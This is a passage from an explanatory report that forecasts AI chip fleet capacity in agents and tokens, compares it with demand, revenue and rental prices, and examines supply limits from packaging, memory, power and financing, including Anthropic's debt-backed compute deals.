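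A fleet's capacity also depends on how many chips are linked together. B300 servers use the same silicon as GB300 racks but connect chips in groups of eight instead of 72, and the index puts a GB300's capacity at about 1.9 times that of a B300. Splitting a model across 72 chips means each holds a seventy-second of it rather than an eighth, which leaves more memory free for users.

The gap between generations was even larger in a separate benchmark. The independent tester Artificial Analysis replays recordings of real coding agents on a system to find how many it can run at once without missing targets for speed and time to first response. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. The H200 has more memory than the H100, so if the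 two tests measured the same thing, this ratio should have been smaller than the other test's 25. Forecasters should treat each ratio as specific to its model and speed target.

The same benchmark gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, but those figures aren't suitable for converting a data center's power into agents. Given the number of agents each chip runs, the H200 figure implies only about 540 watts per chip, which is less than the chip's 700-watt rating and far less than the roughly 1,450 watts it needs once installed. A megawatt of data center capacity holds about 690 H200s, so it would run roughly 970 agents.

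### Three growth rates for one fleet

Epoch AI's token calculation from May gives growth of 3.4× a year, between the rates Li found for compute and for the capacity to serve agents.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 8-bit compute (Li) | 2.6× |
| Tokens from a fixed model (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 3.4× |
| Total memory bandwidth (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4.1× |
| Capacity to serve agents (Li) | 4.6× |

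The May figure is a projection for GB200 and GB300 racks. It assumes that their total arithmetic capacity grows 3.4× a year and their total bandwidth 4.1×. In the long run, the amount of work they can serve grows at the slower of these two rates. Capacity for short requests and capacity for long ones grow at almost the same rate in this model. But 3.4× is close to the annual growth in compute since 2022, which includes the surge of 2023. If compute grows only 2.6× a year, the same method projects growth of about 2.6× in the work served.

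Li's figure is higher because it also includes the replacement of old designs by new ones. A simple case shows how large that effect can be. By the index, a GB300 serves ten times as much agent work per unit of 8-bit compute as an H100 (25 / 2.5). Suppose a fleet contains only these two chips, and the GB300s' share of its compute rises from 35% to 70% in a year:

capacity per unit of compute, before = 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.415

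capacity per unit of compute, after = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.73

Agent capacity per unit of compute grows 1.76×. If total compute also grows 2.6×, agent capacity grows 1.76 × 2.6, or about 4.6×. The shares are made up to match the result, but they are plausible for a year in which Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced Hopper as the main product.

The gain from moving to GB300s is limited. In the example, going from 70% GB300s to 100% adds only another 1.37×, and after that capacity grows no faster than compute. A forecast that extends 4.6× a year to 2028 assumes that each new generation will improve on the last as much as the GB300 improved on the H100. Rubin may bring another jump, but about 3× is a safer central guess for 2027, with roughly 2.4× from compute and the rest from newer designs. For short chat requests, which depend more on arithmetic, growth in compute is the better guide.

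These rates exclude improvements to the models. If a developer gets the same quality from a model half the size, the same fleet can do about twice as much work.

### From tokens to agents

To turn tokens into a workforce, divide the fleet's output by the speed of one agent:

number of agents = output tokens per second / tokens per second per agent

The chips in Epoch AI's May calculation could run the following numbers of Kimi K2.6 agents if each agent runs at 35 tokens a second. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, the same number of hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs.

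| Input tokens per request | Agents at once | Agents per chip | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 570 million | 165 | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 | 170 million | 50 | 720 million |
| 128,000 | 14 million | 4 | 60 million |

The middle row's 50 agents per chip is close to the 57.5 that Artificial Analysis measured for a different model. For comparison, the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*, an earlier estimate of this kind posted on the forum LessWrong.

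In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) extended the estimate to the end of 2027. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips anyone can make. A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes, so a billion gigabytes is enough for about 3.5 million GB300s. They then multiplied the number of GB300-equivalents by the number of agents each could run.

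The fleet could run 33 to 167 million agents nonstop on the most capable models, matching the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it could run about 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion employees. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion agents the upper bound because it assumes that agents run on cheap models.

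If Li and Bye used the 57.5 agents per GB300, their estimate of 1.9 billion agents implies about 33 million GB300-equivalents, or 83 million H100e. The sales trends and spending forecasts for 2025 to 2027 suggest that buyers will add 110 to 125 million H100e over the three years, so the hardware estimate looks reasonable and perhaps a little low. The estimate also implies that a GB300 would run only one to five agents on the most capable models.

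### The assumptions that matter most

The number of chips is one of the more certain inputs. The others can change the answer much more:

| Assumption | Low case | High case | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Most capable | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11–57× |
| Input per request, with no reuse of the cache | 128,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 40× |
| Share of compute that runs agents | 20% | 100% | 5× |
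| Hours worked per week | 40 | 168 | 4.2× |
| Speed of each agent | 60 tokens/s | 20 tokens/s | at least 3× |
| Chips counted | Running | Sold | 1.3–1.6× |

The ratio for speed is a minimum because a fleet's total output usually falls when an operator serves each user faster. If total output stayed the same, the fleet could run a third as many agents at three times the speed. The last row assumes that the fleet grows 2.5× a year and that chips take one or two quarters to start running.

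Multiplying all the ratios together would be a mistake because some of them overlap. For example, the estimate of agents per chip for a given model already depends on how long the requests are and how fast the agents run.

For their headline figures, Li and Bye assume that all the new hardware runs agents around the clock. For their revenue estimate, they assume that only 20% of compute serves paying customers, which they describe as conservative. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on inference in 2025, but much of the world's compute isn't used for language models, so 20% is a sensible, cautious figure. Applying it to the headline figures would reduce the number of workers from 140–700 million to 28–140 million.

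The estimate also makes the doubtful assumption that agents work around the clock. An agent waits for tools, tests and people's replies, and customers send more requests during the day than at night. Operators can fill some of the gaps with work that isn't urgent, but they can't save unused capacity for later. If the agents were busy half the time, the estimate would fall to between 14 and 70 million workers, fewer than the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

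Hours are also a rough measure of work. At 35 tokens a second, an agent writes about 1,600 words a minute, and it can finish some programming tasks in minutes that take a person a day. An hour of an agent's time is worth many hours of a person's on those tasks, but much less on others. In a November 2026 test included in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models did real tasks from the organization's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

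## Comparing the supply of AI services with demand

By the end of 2027, the world's AI chips could run between 33 million and 1.9 billion agents, depending on the model. Those agents will do useful work only if people want it and will pay for it. Nobody measures demand for AI directly, so forecasters estimate it from the tokens that companies process, the habits of heavy users, or revenue.

### Counting tokens

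In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the supply of tokens with two figures for tokens processed. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and the research group Exponential View estimated that all providers together were processing about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing about 10× a year. At that pace, the world total would have reached about 16 billion a second by November.

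These totals combine input and output tokens. By the same count, Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s could have processed 65 to 180 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if all of them had served Kimi K2.6. That is 13 to 36 times the 5 billion tokens a second, yet by spring Anthropic was limiting its paying customers' usage.

The capacity figure is generous because it assumes that every chip serves a fairly cheap model. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost, so GPT-5.5 probably costs about 3.75 times as much to serve. If all 5 billion tokens came from models like GPT-5.5, and only a fifth of the chips served customers, supply would be just 0.7 to 1.9 times demand. The same token count could therefore mean a large surplus or a shortage, depending on which models customers use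 and how many chips serve them.

How long a surplus lasts depends on its size and on both growth rates:

years until demand overtakes supply = ln(supply / demand) / ln(demand growth / supply growth)

If demand grows 10× a year and supply grows 3.4×, a twofold surplus of supply lasts eight months and a 13-fold surplus lasts 2.4 years. If supply instead grows 4.6× a year, the rate Li found for the capacity to serve agents, these surpluses last 11 months and 3.3 years.

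The 10× figure probably overstates the growth in demand for a fixed model. Agents resend long conversations, which adds input tokens that take little compute to process, and small models may account for much of the growth. Google's total also includes search summaries, which users get for free.

Tokens differ greatly in value, too. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. According to The State of AI, Vercel's August figures show that Anthropic received 65% of the spending for 30% of the tokens. Anthropic's tokens therefore cost about 4.3 times as much, on average, as other companies' tokens.

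### Scaling up heavy users

Another approach is to ask how many tokens software engineers would use if all of them worked like the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily:

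30 million × 0.47 × (1 to 25 million tokens) / 86,400 seconds ≈ 160 million to 4 billion output tokens a second

The same Nvidia chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with short requests but only 500 million with very long ones. Engineers alone could therefore use up the supply if their requests were long enough.

The top of the range is unrealistic because it treats a spending limit as typical use. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 on 250 working days, they would spend about $1.1 trillion a year, more than five times the revenue of the whole generative AI market. Uber's spending is a better guide for 2026. The business school IMD reports that 5,000 Uber engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. At that rate, 14 million engineers would spend $85–340 billion a year. Even that would strain employers, since Uber used up its 2026 AI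 budget in four months.

The survey is out of date, but even if every engineer now used AI daily, the estimates would only double. The uncertainty about how much AI each engineer uses matters more.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Revenue counts only work that somebody paid for, so it is a better guide to lasting demand. But revenue depends on price as well as volume, and AI prices have fallen very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year.

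For example, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, the decline slows to a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

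Customers' bills can still rise, because they use more AI as it gets cheaper. Suppose that the price of a task falls 10× in a year and customers buy 30 times as many:

growth in spending = 30 / 10 = 3×

The number of chips needed grows by a different amount, which depends on why the price fell. Suppose that better models cut the compute per task by a factor of 4, cheaper chips cut the cost of compute by 1.4, and competition cut the developer's markup by 1.8. Together these make the task about 10 times cheaper (4 × 1.4 × 1.8), but only the factor of 4 saves compute:

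growth in compute needed = 30 / 4 = 7.5×

growth in the compute bill = 7.5 / 1.4 ≈ 5.4×

The developer's revenue triples while its compute bill grows more than fivefold. A forecaster who divided the growth in use by the whole fall in price would conclude that the developer needed only three times the compute.

Lower prices sometimes add little revenue. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39% that month, so spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% in October. One month could be a fluke, but it shows that token growth can be a misleading guide to revenue.

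The average price also doesn't show that flagship and cheaper models have followed different trends. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz found that prices for the leading developers' flagship models had mostly risen up to July 2026. Google's rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. But that July, OpenAI cut the price of its cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Customers who always want the newest flagship model may never benefit from the 13× decline.

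### Revenue and compute bills

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The table also shows compute and infrastructure costs as a share of revenue, from TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

| Anthropic | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
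|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.8 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from previous quarter | | over 140% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure | | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Share of revenue | | 48% | 58% |

Anthropic's compute bill rose 78% in the third quarter, while its revenue rose 47%. Expensive short-term rentals explain part of the difference. Price cuts and discounts explain less, because they reduced revenue by only about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown 52%.

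The slowdown may have been sharper than the quarterly figures suggest. Blodget (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that revenue barely grew from July to September. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July, or $5.4 billion a month. If July brought in that much, August and September averaged $5.8 billion, only 7% more, whereas revenue had been growing by roughly a third every month in the second quarter. But July's revenue was probably lower than the end-of-month rate implies, so growth may not have stopped as abruptly as Blodget suggests.

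Forkast reports that OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter. Its annualized revenue was over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier, according to You and Bye. That is less than the roughly $50 billion it has committed to spend on compute in 2026, so OpenAI depends on investors to pay for part of its compute. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, more than covers its compute bill.

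Comparing Anthropic's revenue directly with OpenAI's is misleading because, when a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price while OpenAI records only its own share.

### Usage limits and rental prices

In late March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic had made subscribers' limits run out faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports that frequent outages pushed some of Anthropic's business customers to competitors. OpenAI set new daily limits for its Plus subscribers.

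Lennart Heim, a researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that companies limit usage on flat-rate plans because a subscriber who uses AI ten times as heavily costs roughly ten times as much to serve but pays the same fee. Companies could have raised prices, but Heim thinks they preferred limits so that everyone kept some access.

If demand were weak, companies would have spare chips and would loosen usage limits to attract users. Axios reported that OpenAI said it would double its limits when Anthropic tightened its own, so the shortage was probably worse at Anthropic than across the industry. A company with plenty of chips might still cap flat-rate plans to avoid losing money on heavy users, so limits that tighten only at peak hours are better evidence of a shortage. Outages are weaker evidence, since faulty software can cause them even when a company has enough chips.

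Rental prices are the best evidence of how supply compares with demand because they reflect the whole market. They rose about 30% in early 2026, although older chips normally get cheaper as faster ones arrive. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October. The $2.74 transaction price is more reliable because owners can advertise any price. At that rate, a year of continuous rental brings in about $24,000, close to the $26,000 that a new H100 cost in 2025. That is a high return for a chip design from 2022, even though the owner also has to pay for the server, the building and electricity.

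Newer chips rent for even more per unit of compute. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts a B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November and a B300 at $10.85. At 2.5 H100e per chip, those prices are about $3.80 and $4.30 per H100e-hour. Renters probably pay more because these chips serve agents much better than their arithmetic rates suggest.

In a glut, rental prices would fall a long way before owners switched chips off. An installed H100 uses about 1.45 kilowatts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs around 15 cents an hour. An owner with no better offer would gain by renting it out for well under a dollar an hour.

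### Will paying customers keep up?

Investment already far exceeds revenue. Four hyperscalers are on course for $750–770 billion of capital spending in 2026, while the whole generative AI market brings in about $200 billion a year. These figures overstate the gap because the equipment lasts for years and some of it serves other businesses, but AI revenue would still have to grow severalfold to justify spending at this rate.

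Coding agents may have given revenue a single large boost. As You and Bye point out, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, but only threefold in 2024. Growth from coding agents could slow in the same way unless models become good enough to do another large kind of work.

Customers are also moving to cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reports data from the corporate spending platform Ramp showing that the average price American businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, and that frontier models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

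A slowdown would be dangerous for a developer with large fixed commitments. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers without long-term contracts, but about $448 billion of its spending commitments fall due by the end of 2030. If nearly all of that is for compute, Anthropic would need about $770 billion of revenue over the same period to keep its compute bill at 58% of revenue. Revenue would have to grow about 50% a year from its current rate of $68 billion a year. That is far slower than its recent growth but very fast for a company of its size, and new commitments would require even more revenue.

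The main evidence that supply is the limit is what buyers pay for chips. Anthropic rented expensive short-term capacity even though doing so pushed the company into an operating loss. In November, token prices fell while chip rental prices rose, which suggests that developers were competing harder for customers but chips were still scarce. Demand also exceeded the leading developers' plans. Tech Brew reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend nearly $65 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI's commitment and two quarters of Anthropic's bills together already exceed that.

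Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

| Evidence | If supply is the limit | If demand is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gets many new chips for serving users | Revenue soon rises | Revenue barely changes |
| H100 rental prices | Stay high as newer chips arrive | Fall toward running costs |
| Short-term rentals | Cost more than long contracts | Cost less than existing long contracts |
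| Flagship model prices | Hold steady or rise | Fall as developers compete for customers |

The third quarter was a partial test of the first row. Anthropic's revenue grew much more slowly than its compute bill, which suggests that a shortage of chips was no longer the only limit on its revenue growth. But the test is inconclusive, because higher rental prices accounted for some of the increase in the bill and some of the chips may have been used for research.

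On balance, chip supply limited AI services more than demand did through November 2026, though growth in paying demand had begun to slow. For 2027, forecasters can safely assume that nearly all new chips will be used once installed, because even low-paying work earns more than leaving them idle. It's much less certain that those chips will earn enough to pay for the ones developers want in 2028 and later.

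## Checking what could slow the growth

If the spending forecasts are right, buyers will add 66 to 79 million H100e in 2027. To do that, they will need enough chips from the factories, buildings with the power to run them, and a great deal of borrowed money. Chips were the scarcest of these in late 2026, so a forecaster should check chip supply first.

### Packaging, memory and logic

An AI chip combines a processor, cut from a silicon wafer, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the processors, which the industry calls logic, and packages them using a process named CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The number of finished chips depends on whichever is scarcest: logic, memory or packaging.

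An input is more likely to limit growth if AI chips already use most of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but more packaging or memory required new production lines. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025, when HBM replaced it as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity.

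By late 2026 all three were short. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported shortages in TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes as well as in packaging. Logic has become a limit partly because new AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin use the 3nm process. TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. But TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

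The best figures are for packaging. The estimates up to 2025 come from Epoch AI. The 2026 and 2028 estimates come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The 2027 estimate is market talk, reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
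| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (estimate) | 130,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 (reported) | at least 200,000 | 1.5× |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | 1.3× |

We can turn these into a forecast of compute. Averaging the start and end of each year, capacity rose from about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 100,000 in 2026, or 1.86×. The compute of chips sold grew about 2.5×, so each wafer carried about 1.34 times as much compute as the year before. If that gain repeats, then

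2027: (165,000 / 100,000) × 1.34 ≈ 2.2×

2028: (230,000 / 165,000) × 1.34 ≈ 1.9×

The 2027 figure falls in the middle of the 2.0× to 2.4× range estimated from spending, which is reassuring because the two estimates use different data. The 2028 figure suggests that growth will slow unless packaging expands faster than TSMC has planned.

Packaging is probably the easiest of the three shortages to relieve. New equipment takes up to eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, so a decision in early 2027 could still add capacity that year. Other packaging companies are expanding too (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Logic capacity takes longer to add. TSMC has about 25 construction projects under way, but an extra 3nm factory in Taiwan won't start mass production until the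 first half of 2028. Its second Arizona factory will start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

Memory looks like the hardest shortage to resolve. SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The company told investors that customers want more than twice what it can supply and that its output is effectively sold out through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Its contracts are better evidence than these statements, because a supplier with an 80% profit margin has a strong incentive to emphasize scarcity. Fourteen large customers have signed long-term agreements, typically for five years and backed by deposits, that cover over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

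HBM is made from DRAM, the same kind of memory ordinary servers use. SK Hynix expects the DRAM market to grow only about 25% in 2027, so for HBM to grow much faster, manufacturers would have to shift production away from other memory. That is one reason server memory has become so expensive.

Buyers can also get more AI chips from the same supply of memory dies by using shorter HBM stacks. For example, 120 million dies make 10 million stacks of 12 layers or 15 million stacks of 8. The shorter stacks let a chipmaker build 50% more AI chips, though each has a third less memory unless the dies hold more. SK Hynix says that higher-capacity dies in the next generation will make up a good part of the loss. The change would still matter for forecasts, because it would raise a fleet's FLOP/s faster than its capacity to serve agents. In the year to late 2026, capacity to serve agents grew faster than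 FLOP/s.

### Building and powering the sites

A longer construction time slows growth if developers wait for one site before they build a much larger one. If each site is *k* times as large as the last and takes *L* years to deliver, then

growth of the largest site per year = *k*^(1/*L*)

A tenfold step every two years gives 3.2× a year. Stretching the step to three years cuts that to 2.2×.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer. xAI built Colossus 1, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but a cluster of that size more typically takes one to two years. Sites of more than a gigawatt take one to three years, and some take longer. The main example of a slow project was Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI then expected in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began.

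Hyperion has since become a counterexample to the earlier analysis. Epoch AI now expects it to be the world's largest site by January 2028, and estimates that a gigawatt site usually takes 2.1 years to build. Larger projects may still take longer than small ones, but the delay has been much shorter than the earlier analysis implied. The formula also ignores the fact that developers overlap their projects.

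Epoch AI's researchers once worried most about electricity as a limit. Their 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, found that power would probably constrain training before chip production did. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use that kilowatt cost about $17,000, so building the plant adds only about 5% to the cost. Delays are a bigger obstacle. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, so a developer that generates power on site can avoid the longest waits.

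Total power looks sufficient for 2027. SK Hynix's finance chief expects the power capacity that cloud companies have secured to more than double that year. Compute per watt at record-breaking sites has improved about 1.4× a year, so doubling the power would support nearly 2.9 times as much compute, more than the chip factories are likely to supply. TSMC sent a team to inspect power and data center construction in the United States and still concluded that demand for its chips exceeded supply.

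Even after a company secures power, its buildings can be finished late. The late deliveries that led Microsoft to cut its spending forecast also left its third-quarter spending roughly 10% below plan (王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Such delays can push a company's capacity from one quarter to the next. They would hold back the world total only if they kept getting longer, or if chip production sped up enough to overtake construction.

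### Why developers don't train for years

A developer short of chips can train for longer, but its model may be outdated by the time training finishes. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have become about 1.4× longer each year since 2020.

Suppose that chips and methods together improve by a factor of *g* each year, and that a developer wants to finish on a fixed date. A run of *T* years does an amount of work proportional to *T*, using technology that is *T* years old at the end:

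value of the run ∝ *T* × *g*^(−*T*)

This is largest when *T* = 1 / ln *g*. If methods improve 3× a year and chip price-performance 1.35×, *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% range of 6 to 14 months. If methods improve 10× a year, as Ho guesses, the best length is under five months.

If the past trend continues, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute has been growing 5× a year, and without the 1.4× a year that comes from longer runs, it would grow about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, adding new ones partway through a run, or spreading the run over several sites. All three options take chips from other work. The limit applies only to training, so it doesn't directly affect how many users a fleet can serve.

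### When capital spending passed cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before any investment, and free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that cash capex at five hyperscalers was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter.

The table compares the free cash flow that 王 reports with the dates when Epoch AI's trend lines crossed for each company.

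| Company | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Projected crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | −$9.1 billion | Q1 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Q3 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Q3 2028 |

Together, the four companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by about $26 billion. The fifth company, Oracle, was already spending more than its operating cash flow when Epoch AI made the projection. The projected date was right even though neither capex nor operating cash flow followed its earlier trend. Cash capex at the four was 108% higher than a year earlier and operating cash flow only 10% higher, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026).

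One quarter can exaggerate the problem. Alphabet's deficit would have been less than half as large without a $5.2 billion European fine, and the company also spent cash building up a stock of TPUs to sell. Amazon collects much of its cash in the last quarter of the year, so the total could briefly turn positive again. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for different ways of fitting the trends.

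The gap between capex and cash flow would widen quickly if Epoch AI's two growth rates resumed. If the two started out equal, capex would be 1.70 times its starting level after a year and cash flow 1.23 times, so hyperscalers would have to fund 28% of their capex from other sources. After two years, that share would be 48%. They can draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares (The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*).

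### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

Frontier developers have far less cash than hyperscalers, so lending to them is a harder test of whether lenders will finance compute. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected to the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

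The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several banks. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it.

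The debt has three layers, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and the B lenders get only what is left. If the proceeds don't fully repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom covers the shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion.

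Suppose the whole $34.5 billion is outstanding and the racks sell for 40% of that, or $13.8 billion. The A lenders take all the proceeds, and Broadcom pays the $16.2 billion they are still owed. The B lenders lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the A lenders would get their money back without Broadcom's help and the B lenders would lose $2.5 billion. The A lenders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion or Broadcom can't pay.

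The protection is worth roughly the difference between 5.75% and 8.5%, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. That is an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 lenders also get paid before B lenders.

The other part is about $15.2 billion for five data centers. Anthropic rents them through Fluidstack, a company that leases whole sites from developers. For each one, a project company borrows to build the site, then repays the loan from Fluidstack's rent.

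| Site | Developer | Computing power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

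Using several developers let Anthropic secure sites that already had grid connections and permits, so work on them could go ahead in parallel.

Google takes on part of the risk that Fluidstack will stop paying. At Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, it received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Google's promise for each building starts only when the lease does, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has committed to pay for finishing the buildings. The lenders charge 7.75% interest, which suggests they see some risk both before and after the leases start.

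Epoch AI concludes from this case that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute. Anthropic only needed a promise of future payments that lenders would accept, not $50 billion of its own. Some lenders accepted that promise without Broadcom's support. Anthropic's revenue has since grown severalfold, so it can now make much larger promises.

### The case that money will run out

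The deal may be hard to repeat at a much larger scale. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe it as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At about $34.5 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of chips would require up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share of that debt, its guarantees would total about $600 billion, compared with its 2025 AI chip revenue of about $20 billion. Repayments on the early deals would reduce the total somewhat, but lenders would still have to find other guarantors or take much more of the risk themselves.

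The protection is also weakest when lenders need it most. Anthropic would probably default only if demand for AI had fallen badly. Used TPU racks would then be worth little, and Broadcom and Google would be losing business too.

Investors have begun to worry about hyperscalers too. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day, a record for the company, after its third-quarter results. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, argues that the AI boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it, though Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities. S&P, the credit rating agency, expects six large spenders to have negative cash flow after investment in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that Arete Research, a London firm, projects a funding gap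 of $600 billion.

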